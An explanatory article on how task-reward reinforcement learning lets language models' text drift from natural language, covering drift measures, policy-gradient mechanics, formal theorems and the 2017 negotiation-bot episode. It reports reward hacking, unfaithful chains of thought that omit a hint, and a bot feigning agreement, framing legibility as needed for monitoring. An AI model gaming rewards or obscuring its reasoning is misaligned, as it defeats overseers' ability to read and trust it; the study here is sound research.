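# How optimising a task reward in reinforcement learning can push a language model's output away from natural language

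## What does it mean to train a language model on a task reward, and what counts as drift?

Language drift happens when a language model's text moves away from natural language during training on a reward. It can appear when developers stop giving a model examples to imitate and instead score its text by a result, such as reaching a deal or answering a mathematics problem correctly. Many different texts can earn the same score, including some that no person would write. Researchers encountered the problem in the late 2010s in small dialogue and translation systems, whose messages made less sense to people as the systems got better at their tasks. It has returned with reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Drift matters in practice for these models because, as *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues, an overseer can read that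 working for signs of intended misbehaviour, provided it stays readable.

### Learning from text and learning from a score

A language model is a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, the words, pieces of words or single characters into which software cuts a text. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes as

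P(x) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1}),

where the bar means "given". To produce text, a program draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the end, and repeats.

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) built a small bargaining game to study negotiation. Two players see the same pool of five to seven items, made up of books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items, and the whole pool is worth 10 points to each of them. They exchange messages and then separately enter the split they think they agreed on. If the two entries conflict, both players score zero. Suppose the pool holds one book, two hats and three balls, and each hat is worth 3 points to our bot and every other item is worth 1. The bot has written "I would like the", and its probabilities for the next word are 0.5 for "balls", 0.3 for "hats" and 0.2 for "book".

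Developers can train this bot to imitate human-written text, called reference text. If a person in a transcript wrote "I would like the hats", they adjust the model to make "hats" more probable at that point. They do this by reducing the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the human's word, which is about 1.2 when the probability of "hats" is 0.3 and about 0.7 when it is 0.5. They do the same for every other token in the transcript, including "would" and "the", so each step also trains the model in grammar, even if that isn't the developers' aim. Training an existing model this way on a chosen set of examples is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Its weakness is that the bot copies how people bargain as well as how they use English.

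The alternative is to let the bot play. Suppose it gets both hats and one ball, worth 7 points. That 7 is a task reward, a number that scores how well the text achieved its goal. Policy-gradient reinforcement learning then makes the tokens from high-scoring games more probable and those from low-scoring games less probable. According to Lambert, fine-tuning on examples updates the model token by token, while reinforcement learning from feedback works on the response as a whole. Here one number scores the entire conversation, so the bot would have got the same 7 for writing "hats hats me ball" if that had led to the same split.

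### Four kinds of reward

Points in the bargaining game are a reward for *task success*. A bot's wording affects its score only by influencing the other player, and if that player is a second bot learning at the same time, this influence need not depend on English.

An *automatic metric* is a formula that scores the text itself, usually against a reference. The standard one in translation is BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many words and short runs of words it shares with a human translation. BLEU takes little compute and is repeatable, but it penalises accurate paraphrases. For example, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, give "a pair of elephants and a large feline" as a faithful rendering of "2 elephants and 1 lion", though the two share only the words "elephants" and "and".

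A *reward model* is a second model trained to predict how people would rate a text. People compare pairs of responses, and the reward model learns from their choices to give any new response a single score. For our bot, it might rate how courteous and clear the messages are. Wording does affect this reward, to the extent that the reward model has learned what people like about it. Lambert calls this signal at best a proxy for the real objective, which is why training too hard against it gives bad results.

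The fourth kind is a *checked final answer*. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for replacing the reward model with a program that checks the result, for example on mathematics problems. If the bot is asked what two hats and a ball are worth to it, "7" earns a point and "8" earns nothing. In the purest form of RLVR, nothing else affects the score, but the original version also subtracted a KL penalty, a deduction that grows as the model moves away from its starting point.

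A model trained this way usually writes out its reasoning before its final answer, for example "Two hats at 3 points make 6, the ball adds 1, so 7." This text is called a chain of thought. In the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, a long enough series of reasoning steps has to pass through the written tokens, so Korbak and colleagues liken the chain of thought to working memory. If the reward is for the answer alone, training shapes this text only through its contribution to a correct result.

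### Measuring the distance

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text, with lower values meaning better prediction. A perplexity of 5 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. Researchers can measure the perplexity of a bot's messages under a model of English that was not trained on the task reward, or the perplexity of human messages under the bot. Lewis and colleagues measured human messages under the bot, and cautioned that perplexity may rise after training simply because the bot makes different strategic choices about what to say.

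KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions P and Q the formula is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)],

which is zero when the two agree everywhere. Suppose reward training moves our bot from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for "balls", "hats" and "book" to 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, the divergence of the new distribution from the old is about 0.55. Taken in the other direction it is about 0.65, so it matters which distribution comes first.

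That example also shows the limit of measuring distance from the starting model. The bot has moved a fair distance, but it has only learned that hats earn reward, and every sentence it writes is still good English. Distance from the starting model is easy to compute and is what a KL penalty controls, but drift is distance from natural language. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, formally define drift as a KL divergence from the distribution of human language, but concede that nobody can compute that distribution. Every practical measure is therefore a proxy. BLEU is one of the better proxies where it applies, because a falling score against a human reference suggests that the wording, the meaning or both have changed. It requires knowing what the message should have said, which is why Lee and colleagues chose translation.

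### The kinds of drift

Under this definition, a model has drifted only if its writing changed during training on a reward. A model that wrote clumsy English before training and writes equally clumsy English afterwards has not drifted. Neither has a model that writes in cipher because a user asked it to.

*Structural drift* is loss of grammar and fluency, though a reader can usually still understand the message. Our bot starts with "I would like both hats and one ball" and ends with "hats two ball one me". *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) cites a real case from a guessing game, where "is it a cat?" became "is cat?".

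In *semantic drift*, words or sentences come to mean something other than their ordinary meaning, though the grammar can still be perfect. For example, a bot writes "I would like the book, please", and its partner hands over both hats every time. *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) reduces the problem to a game with two shapes and two buttons. One player sees a triangle or a square and sends either "push red" or "push blue". The other player reads the message and presses a button, and both score if the button is the right one for the shape. The reward depends only on the shape and the button, so the players can earn the maximum by using the messages as in English or by swapping their meanings, so that "push red" means blue and "push blue" means red. The meanings of human words change too, but Jacob and colleagues point out that they are remarkably stable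 given how quickly the tasks people use language for change.

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) describes a subtler case. A speaker program was trained to describe one of two pictures so that a listener program could pick it out. In one test the speaker's message was "Mike has a hat". This was true of both pictures, so a human could only guess, but the listener program chose correctly because the sentence had acquired a further meaning between the two programs. Lazaridou and colleagues call this pragmatic drift and treat it as a separate type. It is also semantic drift in the wide sense, since what the sentence conveys has changed.

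*Degenerate text* has collapsed into repetition or word salad, such as "balls balls balls balls balls". One of the speakers in the picture game, trained on reward with no constraint to limit drift, produced a description consisting largely of the word "camping". Such text is drift by any measure of distance, but it deserves its own name because the repetition seems to add nothing to the meaning, whereas "Hats two ball one me" still conveys an offer. Sullivan and Koller exclude such repetition from their analysis and study only new usage that is internally coherent.

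### Hard cases

Specialist jargon is not drift if some community uses it that way, even if most people can't understand it. The relevant reader is someone who is competent in the task but doesn't know the model's private habits. A harder case is a sentence that Sullivan and Koller quote as typical of the style users have nicknamed "Claudish", after Anthropic's Claude models: "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land." This means that only owners can merge. A programmer will recognise every part of the sentence but find that no colleague talks like this. The style counts as mild drift if it arose in reward training, but the quotation doesn't show whether it did.

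The same test applies to shorthand. Someone doing sums on scrap paper writes "2×3=6, +1=7", and a model that does the same is writing as people write for that purpose. If two bots come to use "hh b" to mean "I take both hats and a ball", that is structural drift, even if the code is efficient and a patient observer could work it out.

When a model switches cleanly from one language to another, the change is best treated as a loss of legibility for a particular reader rather than as drift, because the output is still natural language. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) grades legibility, which is how well an outside reader can follow a text, on a scale from 0 to 4. It gives 0 to a flawless German solution to an English question, because the person who asked may not read German and a monitor ought to flag an unexpected switch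 as an anomaly. Sullivan and Koller are unsure whether mixing languages is true drift, since bilingual people do it all the time. Mixing should count as drift only when it follows no pattern that bilingual speakers would recognise. Few studies check for such a pattern, so reports of language mixing are weak evidence of drift by themselves.

A fluent but false statement does not count as drift. If the bot writes "I have no use for the hats" so that it can get them while giving up less in return, the bluff works only because the other player takes the words in their ordinary sense. Honest mistakes are not drift either, though it can be hard to tell a mistake from a shift in meaning in a single text. Sullivan and Koller show a model that treats the price of a dog's grooming as the price of the dog, and they read this as a change in what the words refer to, but one such passage could equally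 be a mistake. To establish semantic drift, we would need to see the odd usage recur and the model or its partner keep acting correctly on it.

### Two neighbouring problems

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. It overlaps with drift when the exploit is itself strange text, as when a model repeats one token because an automatic sentiment scorer happens to rate it highly. But hacking often occurs without drift. A bot that finds a bug in the scoring program and claims all six items can do so in ordinary English, and Korbak and colleagues note that models exploiting flaws in their rewards have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning. Drift can also occur without hacking. For example, two bots may divide the hats as intended, but in a language only they can use.

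Unfaithful reasoning, in which a chain of thought misrepresents how the model reached its answer, is also close to drift. If a question includes the hint "a colleague thinks it is 7", a model may follow the hint while writing out readable arithmetic that never mentions it. *Lie to Me* (2026), summarising earlier experiments, describes a structural gap between the reasoning that models report and the factors that drive their answers, and adds that different measures of faithfulness have given divergent results on the same data. Emmons and colleagues set faithfulness aside for the more basic reason that nobody can yet read a model's internal computation well enough to compare the text with it. Legibility is easier to grade, but it doesn't measure truth. In their scheme, a chain of thought that invokes an imaginary "Newton's law of triangles" still gets full marks because a person can follow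 it.

Faithfulness and legibility may nonetheless move together in training. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) compared models trained for faithfulness, for correct answers, or for both, and used another language model to grade legibility. Training for faithfulness alone raised legibility by an average of 1.5 points over the original model. Training for correctness alone lowered it by 2.1 points, the worst result. That drop is still small, given that the combined method averaged 94.1.

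## Why does a task reward not hold a model to natural language?

In that last experiment, the writing became slightly less clear even though the reward for correct answers did not penalise clear writing. This can happen without the reward favouring strange text. If strange and ordinary text can earn the same score, nothing in the training corrects the model once it moves away from ordinary text.

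### The two objectives side by side

Let x be the prompt, which for our bot is the pool of items and its private values, and let y be everything the model writes in response. The model gives each possible text a probability π(y | x). Supervised fine-tuning minimises the loss

L(π) = −E[log π(y | x)], with y drawn from the reference texts,

whereas reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward

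J(π) = E[R(x, y)], with y drawn from the model itself.

Here E stands for an average, R(x, y) is the reward, and all logarithms are natural.

Suppose "I would like both hats and one ball" and "hats two ball one me" both lead to a deal worth 7 points. If the bot writes the first with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.3, they contribute 7 × 0.6 + 7 × 0.3 = 6.3 to the expected reward. Swapping the two probabilities leaves that contribution unchanged. But if the first sentence appears in the human transcripts, the swap raises the supervised loss on it from 0.51 to 1.20. The expected reward depends on the total probability of texts worth 7 points, not on how the model divides it among them. In RLVR, far more texts earn the same reward, since every chain of thought that ends in the right answer scores 1.

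The two formulas also differ in where the text comes from. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) stress in *RL's Razor* that supervised fine-tuning uses a fixed set of outside examples, while reinforcement learning uses samples from the current model and also lowers the probability of those that fail. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* that with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no KL penalty, policy gradient training has the same loss as supervised fine-tuning on the model's own successful outputs. The model is therefore imitating its own text, and if a successful output contains an odd phrase, the next update trains the model to use that phrase.

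### How one score reaches every word

REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient algorithm, rests on an identity that Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, write as

∇J = E[R(y) ∇ log π(y)],

leaving out the prompt for brevity. The symbol ∇ means the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises a quantity fastest. The identity follows from writing J as the sum of π(y)R(y) over all texts and using the fact that ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇ log π(y). In practice a program samples some texts, works out for each one how to make it more probable, and moves the parameters that way in proportion to the text's reward.

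If every reward is positive, this pushes up every text the model happens to sample, including the poor ones. Programs therefore subtract a baseline B, usually the average reward:

∇J = E[(R(y) − B) ∇ log π(y)].

The baseline leaves the average update unchanged, because probabilities always sum to 1 and so their gradients sum to zero. But it makes the updates less noisy. Texts scoring above the average now become more probable, and those scoring below it become less probable.

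The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the same number, R − B, multiplies the gradient for every token. When "I would like both hats and one ball" wins a good deal, "would" gets as much credit as "hats". The same holds for group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular method for RLVR. For each question, GRPO samples a group of responses, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that this gives every token in a response the same number, whatever its position. Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019) had already described the problem for dialogue systems in *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*. A conversation can run to hundreds of words, which makes it hard to determine which of them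 affected the reward.

A word with no effect on the outcome appears at the same rate in failures and successes, so given enough samples, the updates that raise and lower its probability cancel out. Training compares each reward with a baseline, the average reward, so a success earns a weaker update as the average rises. If a success scores 1 and a failure 0, a success is 0.5 above the average when half of all attempts succeed, but only 0.1 above when nine in ten do. A speculative forum post, *A theory regarding the cause of strange words in the CoT*, proposes that odd words grow more common because the average reward rises during training, so that each appearance earns a stronger update. This popular explanation of strange reasoning text is wrong as it stands because it leaves out the baseline.

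### A phrase that does nothing

The pushes cancel only on average, and real batches are small. Suppose our bot begins half of its chains of thought with the phrase "hat-wise", which has no effect on whether the answer is right. In a batch of four, two answers are right and two are wrong, and by coincidence the phrase appears in the chains of thought for both right answers and for neither wrong one.

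Let θ be the log-odds of the phrase, so that its probability is p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), and p = 0.5 corresponds to θ = 0. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to θ is 1 − p = 0.5 for a text with the phrase and −p = −0.5 for a text without it. With a baseline of 0.5, the four texts contribute as follows:

- each right answer: (1 − 0.5) × 0.5 = 0.25
- each wrong answer: (0 − 0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25

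The average is 0.25. With a step size of 1, θ becomes 0.25 and the probability of "hat-wise" rises to about 0.56. Half of the increase in θ comes from the wrong answers, because penalising texts that lack the phrase makes the phrase more probable.

The opposite coincidence is just as likely and would lower the probability to about 0.44. With two right and two wrong answers, each of these extreme splits has a 1 in 16 chance, but milder imbalances are common, and the phrase's probability changes at least a little in 10 out of 16 batches on average. The average change is zero, but the changes add up like the steps of a random walk. After a hundred such batches, the probability will typically have moved from 0.5 to around 0.75 or 0.25. A second training run with different random samples could easily move it in the other direction.

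This drift matters because it tends to persist once a phrase becomes rare. When the phrase's probability has fallen to 0.01, about 96 in every 100 batches of four contain no example of it, and in our setting those batches leave its log-odds unchanged. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) describes the same loop in image generators, where the gradient signal from a kind of output vanishes once the model no longer samples it. In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, each appearance of the phrase in a reference text gives a push on θ of 1 − p, which is 0.5 when p is 0.5 and 0.99 when p is 0.01. Supervised fine-tuning therefore pushes hardest towards wordings the model has nearly lost, and a task reward provides no such push.

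Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, studied a case in which the movement isn't even neutral on average. They consider several equally good options and one bad option, with a separate parameter for each. Under REINFORCE, the average push on an option's parameter is

step size × p × (r − average reward),

where p is the option's current probability and r its reward. Say two good wordings have probabilities 0.5 and 0.3 and a failing one has 0.2. The average reward is 0.8, so the pushes on the good wordings are 0.10 and 0.06 times the step size. Both gain at the expense of the failure, but the commoner one gains more, although neither is better than the other. Dang and colleagues state a theorem that, without a KL penalty and with small enough steps, both REINFORCE and GRPO end up with all the probability on one of the good options,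 and chance plays a part in which. The argument is more convincing for GRPO. In plain REINFORCE, the commoner wording's advantage fades as failures become rare while the random movements continue, so a rare wording might eventually come back.

A further bias comes from clipping, a common safeguard that limits how much one update can multiply a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token at 0.5 can rise to 0.6 in one step, but a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Chen and colleagues found that clipping made models' output more predictable even when a coin flip decided the reward and the average push on any response was therefore zero.

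Chance drift favours wording that is already fairly common. A word salad that the starting model would write once in a billion attempts will almost never appear in a batch, so drift has nothing to amplify. By itself, drift should mostly produce a model that has fewer ways of saying things and overuses a few phrases. Producing text that people can't follow takes a very long training run or some other force.

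### Wording that helps, and wording that fools the scorer

One such force is selection, which favours phrases that appear more often in correct answers. Suppose the bot is right 55% of the time when it writes "hat-wise" and 45% of the time when it doesn't. If it starts out using the phrase half the time, the average push on the phrase's log-odds is 0.025 per batch. Random movement is typically larger, at about 0.125 per batch, but it grows only with the square root of the number of batches, while the steady push grows in proportion to the number itself. If both continued at their starting rates, they would be equal after 25 batches, and after 100 the steady push would have added 2.5, against about 1.25 from chance. Over a long run, even a slight advantage is therefore likely to outweigh chance.

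Unusual wording could help a model earn more reward. A clipped style leaves room for more steps when the program limits response length. A private marker might help the model keep its place in a long calculation. In a dialogue, the other player might respond better to unusual wording. But selection can equally well preserve ordinary language. When a bot bargains with a partner trained on human transcripts, for example, writing English can earn more reward because the partner is more likely to misread anything else.

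Training can also reinforce a useless phrase that tends to appear alongside a useful habit. If the bot happens to write "hat-wise" mostly in chains of thought where it goes on to check its sum, the checking improves the answer, and the reward reinforces the phrase too because one score covers every token. This association can persist from batch to batch, unlike a coincidence in a single batch. It weakens only when the bot samples enough texts that contain one habit without the other.

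Rewarding successful responses changes a model most when its usual text fails. Chen and colleagues discuss an approximation from earlier work in which a model's output becomes more predictable if its already probable responses tend to succeed, and more varied if its improbable ones do. The model can improve on an easy task by doing more of what it usually does, but its successes on a hard task may come from responses it would rarely have written.

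The remaining cause is a form of reward hacking in which the model exploits errors in the reward by producing strange text. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues give the example of a model trained to avoid toxic language, which can end up producing "a single nonsensical but at least nontoxic sequence". Rewards that score the text itself, such as automatic metrics and reward models, are prone to this because their errors depend on wording. A program that checks only the final answer can also make mistakes, but the wording of the chain of thought can't directly cause them because it isn't part of the program's input. In pure RLVR, chance and selection are therefore the main forces that can push the reasoning text away from natural language.

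A different experiment would detect each of the three forces. If chance is responsible, repeating the training with new random samples should produce different oddities. If selection is responsible, rewriting the text in plain English should make the model or its partner less successful. If exploitation is responsible, the apparent gain should disappear when people or a better scorer rate the same texts. The forces can also work in sequence. In the game with two shapes and two buttons, chance could decide that "push red" comes to mean blue. Once both players act on that meaning, a player who goes back to the English meaning loses points, so selection preserves the new one.

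### Where training would end without a penalty

With unlimited samples, sampling noise would matter less, and we can imagine training until the expected reward J can rise no further. J is an average of rewards weighted by probability, so moving probability from a lower-scoring text to a higher-scoring one always increases it. If one message earns 7 and another 6.9, moving 0.01 of probability from the second to the first adds 0.001 to J. At the maximum, the 6.9 message therefore has zero probability.

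The model that maximises the reward writes only the text with the highest reward, or only the texts that tie for it. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They stress that the collapsed model would be optimal even if the program sampled all texts equally often and the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

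Whether this collapse is bad depends on the use. A story generator should produce more than one story. In translation or summarisation, where the model responds to a particular document, Korbak, Perez and Buckley acknowledge that there is a case for caring only about the single best output. But they argue that a full distribution still has value there, for instance because it shows how uncertain the model is. Collapse also differs from drift into gibberish, since the top-scoring text may be an excellent English sentence.

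How much a task reward determines a model's wording depends on the kind of reward. A metric or a reward model gives finely graded scores, so exact ties are rare and only one text, or very few, gets the top score for each prompt. If an error in the scorer gives a strange text the top score, the optimal model writes that text. When the reward checks only the final answer, an enormous number of texts tie at 1. A model that always reasons in good English and one that always reasons in word salad are both optimal if their answers are right, so the result depends on where the model started and how the updates moved it.

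Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues observed the beginnings of collapse in GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters. One task gave a reward of 1 if the text contained the word "amazing", which the original model used in about one text in 10,000. Other tasks rewarded the rarer word "WikiLeaks", any word from a list about politics or science, or a particular label from a sentiment classifier. Across these tasks, REINFORCE quickly reached a high success rate, but the model moved far from its starting point. Each text became more repetitive, and the texts became more like one another. The reward did not require these changes, since a text can contain "amazing" in many ordinary ways.

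Wang and colleagues observed a complete collapse in a much smaller system, a one-layer Transformer trained to find routes through a network of 100 points, with a reward of 1 for any valid route. After the model reached 100% accuracy on its training problems, the number of different correct routes it produced kept falling until it gave only one for each problem. They also prove that, on average, variety cannot recover at this stage. However, their version of policy gradient has no baseline. With a baseline, a batch in which every response succeeds has R − B = 0 for each response and produces no update, so in GRPO this particular kind of narrowing should stop once the model no longer fails.

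A KL penalty would change the optimum. Without one, the objective sets no limit on how far the wording can go.

### Sullivan and Koller's two theorems

Sullivan and Koller turn this last point into a theorem. With P for the distribution of human language, their measure of a model π's drift is

LD(π) = E[D(P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x))],

the KL divergence from human language to the model, averaged over prompts that people would write. The distributions cover whole outputs, each made up of a chain of thought and an answer. The theorems do not require anyone to compute P.

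Take a prompt with just two possible outputs, both with the right answer. One reasons in English, and its probability under the human distribution is 0.99. The other reasons in gibberish and has the remaining 0.01. If the model gives the English output probability q, its drift is

0.99 × log(0.99/q) + 0.01 × log(0.01/(1 − q)).

| Model's probability of the English output | Expected reward | Drift | Supervised loss on human text |
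|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| 0.000001 | 1 | 13.6 | 13.7 |

As the model moves away from English, the expected reward stays at 1. Drift rises without limit, because log(0.99/q) does so as q approaches zero. The loss for supervised fine-tuning on human text rises with it.

*Theorem 1* generalises the first three columns. Sullivan and Koller treat an RLVR run as a sequence of models whose expected reward never falls. They assume that texts have a maximum length and that every text has a nonzero probability under the human distribution and the models. Whatever the starting model, such a sequence can then reach any amount of drift.

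The proof constructs a bad example. For each prompt, pick the chain of thought that people would be least likely to write, and attach the answer most likely to be correct. Let π* be a model that always produces this combination. Now mix it with the starting model π₀:

π_n = (1/(n + 1)) × π₀ + (1 − 1/(n + 1)) × π*.

For n = 1 the mixture is half starting model and half π*, and for n = 99 the starting model makes up only 1% of it. A mixture's expected reward is the average of the two models' expected rewards, weighted in the same proportions. No model can score higher than π*, so every mixture scores at least as well as the starting model and counts as a permitted result of training. As n grows, the probability of every other chain of thought shrinks towards zero. People write those chains of thought, so the divergence goes to infinity.

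Under Theorem 2, supervised fine-tuning can move a model only a finite distance from human language. The theorem treats a fine-tuning run as a sequence of models whose loss on the training distribution never rises. That loss equals a constant plus the KL divergence from the training distribution to the model, so the divergence can't exceed its starting value either. A model that made some text vanishingly improbable would incur a huge loss on it, because the training distribution gives that text at least a little probability. The proof then multiplies this limit on distance from the training data by the largest ratio of a text's probability in human language to its probability in the training data, which gives a limit on distance from human language.

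That ratio is at least 500,000 if people would write a certain explanation half of the time and the training distribution contains it once in a million texts. Supervised fine-tuning on a million cipher texts would teach a model to write in cipher, and Theorem 2 would still hold. The theorem also applies only to the distribution the training examples come from, so it does not cover a model that memorises its examples, which could reduce its loss on them while getting worse on the wider distribution. Imitation therefore keeps a model near natural language only to the extent that the examples are natural and varied.

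### From what training permits to what it does

Theorem 1 shows that reward can rise alongside any amount of drift, but not that policy gradient training will produce any. The proof goes from the starting model to the mixture in one step, without sampling or gradients. A real training program would have to find the least human chain of thought among an astronomical number of alternatives, and it can only reinforce text that the model has produced. Sullivan and Koller accept this, writing that RLVR provides a setting in which drift can arise but "does not in itself *cause* language drift to occur".

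A separate problem with their measure is that it penalises a model for no longer writing some of the things people write. Suppose people explain a sum in two equally good English ways, each with probability 0.495, and write gibberish with probability 0.01. A model that almost always uses the first explanation, and produces each of the other two outputs with probability one in a million, has a drift of about 6.2. A model that writes gibberish 99% of the time and splits the rest evenly between the two explanations has a drift of about 4.5. The measure therefore assigns more drift to the model that writes good English in a narrow style than to the model that writes mostly gibberish.

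The same feature affects Theorem 1. If we replace the least human chain of thought in the proof with the most natural English one, drift still goes to infinity, because the model still stops producing everything else that people write. "Unbounded drift" in the theorem therefore includes the distribution collapse that Korbak, Perez and Buckley described, even when the remaining text is clear.

Measuring the divergence from the model to human language instead ranks the two models more sensibly, at about 0.7 for the narrow one and 4.5 for the one that writes gibberish. But under Sullivan and Koller's assumptions, this reversed divergence always has a finite maximum, which a model reaches by always writing the text least probable in human language. Theorem 1 would therefore no longer hold as stated, because its infinite divergence depends on the original direction. The maximum would still be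 very high for long texts, since improbability multiplies with each token, and a task reward would still do nothing to keep a model away from it.

The direction of the divergence also matters in training. Lambert explains that supervised fine-tuning corresponds to a divergence measured on outside data, which forces the model to spread probability over everything in that data. Reinforcement learning corresponds to the reverse divergence, measured on the model's own samples. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) compares the two in a simulation, using a distribution with one peak for old knowledge and one for a new task. When training with the outside-data divergence had achieved 90% of the possible gain on the new task, overlap with the old distribution had fallen by 0.12. Training with the reverse divergence moved the distribution towards the new task and left the old peak largely intact.

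Shenfeld and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models, and their result is the strongest evidence against reading Theorem 1 as a forecast. They trained a 3-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen 2.5 on mathematics, science questions and tool use. For reinforcement learning, they used a reward based only on success or failure, with no KL penalty. When the models performed equally well on the new task, those trained by reinforcement learning had moved less from their starting point than those trained on examples, and had kept more of their other skills. They conclude that, among the many ways of solving a task, reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the original model, and they prove a version of this for a simplified setting.

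If training moved a model only as far as the nearest model that always succeeds, it would mostly preserve ordinary wording. Suppose a model solves a problem in English with probability 0.297, solves it in gibberish with probability 0.003, and otherwise fails. The nearest model that always succeeds drops the failures and keeps the successes in their original proportions, so it writes English 99% of the time. The wording stays because the model started with it and could reach full success without changing it, even though the reward does not favour English.

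Shenfeld and colleagues also say that supervised fine-tuning can take a model arbitrarily far from its starting point. This is compatible with Theorem 2, which limits the model's drift from human language, because fine-tuning on human transcripts may move a model far from where it began while bringing it closer to human language. In reinforcement learning, the starting model is the only anchor, and it acts indirectly, through the texts that the model happens to sample.

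That hold also depends on the model being able to succeed in its usual wording. The nearest model that succeeds at the task can still be far from the starting model. If ordinary reasoning almost never solves a problem, the few successes that training can reinforce may already look unlike the model's normal writing. Sullivan and Koller hypothesise that drift arises in this situation, when the task is new to the model. Shenfeld and colleagues measured distance from the starting model and scores on other tasks, not whether people could still follow the text.

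## What happened when dialogue agents were trained to succeed?

Early dialogue systems give some idea of how well a model keeps its original language when it is trained on a reward. The bot in the game of books, hats and balls imitated people fluently at first, and was then trained with a reward that depended only on the deals it made.

### Teaching a bot to bargain

Lewis and colleagues paid crowd workers to play the game in pairs and collected 5,808 conversations. The workers wrote 7.6 words per message on average and reached a deal in about 80% of games. The researchers then trained a small recurrent network, which processes text one token at a time, to imitate these transcripts. It wrote fluent English but bargained badly because it compromised too readily. To improve its bargaining, the researchers had it play 4,086 simulated games and updated it with REINFORCE, using its average score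 so far as the baseline.

One of two ways Lewis and colleagues protected the bot's English was to freeze its partner, a copy of the imitation model that did not learn from the games. They had found that when both players kept learning, their messages diverged from human language. A partner that keeps learning can adapt to whatever the bot writes, but a frozen one has been trained only on the English in the transcripts and is likely to misread anything else.

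The other safeguard was to keep training the bot to imitate people during the reward training. After every four reinforcement learning updates, the program made one supervised update on the human conversations. That update used a learning rate five times higher, so it may have done more to keep the bot's output close to English than the four-to-one ratio suggests. Lewis and colleagues give no results for a bot with only one of the safeguards, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

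| | Imitation only | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Average score against the frozen model | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Average score against people | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| Games with people that ended in a deal | 76.5% | 67.3% |
| Perplexity of human test messages | 5.47 | 5.86 |

The bot's English deteriorated little. The rise in perplexity means that a typical eight-word human message became about 40% less probable under the trained bot. On another measure, the bot became very slightly more human-like. When the researchers ranked 2,083 human messages by their probability under the bot at a given point in a dialogue, the message the person had sent came 518th on average, compared with 522nd before the training. The people who tested the bots had been told they were playing with other people, and few seemed to realise they were playing with bots.

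Even the small rise in perplexity may reflect the change of strategy that Lewis and colleagues cautioned about rather than worse English. A bot that has learned to hold out for more will assign "OK, deal" a lower probability at a point where most people would have accepted.

The bot's advantage did not carry over to negotiations with people. It tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, which worked on the frozen model, but people often preferred to leave with nothing. Lewis and colleagues state that their reward-trained bots outperformed the imitation model against people. For the bot in the table, this is true only of games that ended in a deal, where it averaged 6.4 and the imitation model averaged 6.2. If failed games count as zero, it did worse than the imitation model.

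A further version also planned ahead. Before each turn, it simulated how the conversation might continue after each of ten possible messages and sent the most promising one. It averaged 8.0 in completed deals with people but completed only 57.2% of its games. The bot often opened with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which frustrated its human partners. Lewis and colleagues suggest that it had picked up a pattern from the transcripts, where people rarely go on bargaining after such an opening. This behaviour is the closest thing to semantic drift in their results, since the bot used words of agreement without agreeing.

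### The exchange that made the news

Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* (2017) reprints the most famous example of language drift, which is not in the paper but appeared in an article in The Atlantic that June. A bot called Bob begins with "i can i i everything else" and a row of full stops. Alice, the other bot, replies "balls have zero to me" and repeats "to me" until it has appeared eight times. They continue like this for twelve messages.

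Mike Lewis told the fact-checking site Snopes that some initial experiments had rewarded the bots only for achieving their goal. After thousands of conversations with each other, the bots were using words in ways that people wouldn't. Dhruv Batra, another of the researchers, had told a reporter that "there was no reward to sticking to English language."

By the end of July, newspapers had turned this into a story about researchers who panicked and shut down their bots. According to The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots* (2017), the Sun asked "Are machines taking over?" and an Australian television channel spoke of an "artificial intelligence emergency". Lewis told Snopes that there had been no panic and that the project was still running. The team did stop those experiments, but only because it wanted bots that could talk to people, and it then changed the training.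 Facebook's own announcement of the research had given the private language as the reason for freezing the partner. The Independent's *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down after they start talking* (2017) now carries a note that fear was not the reason for the shutdown.

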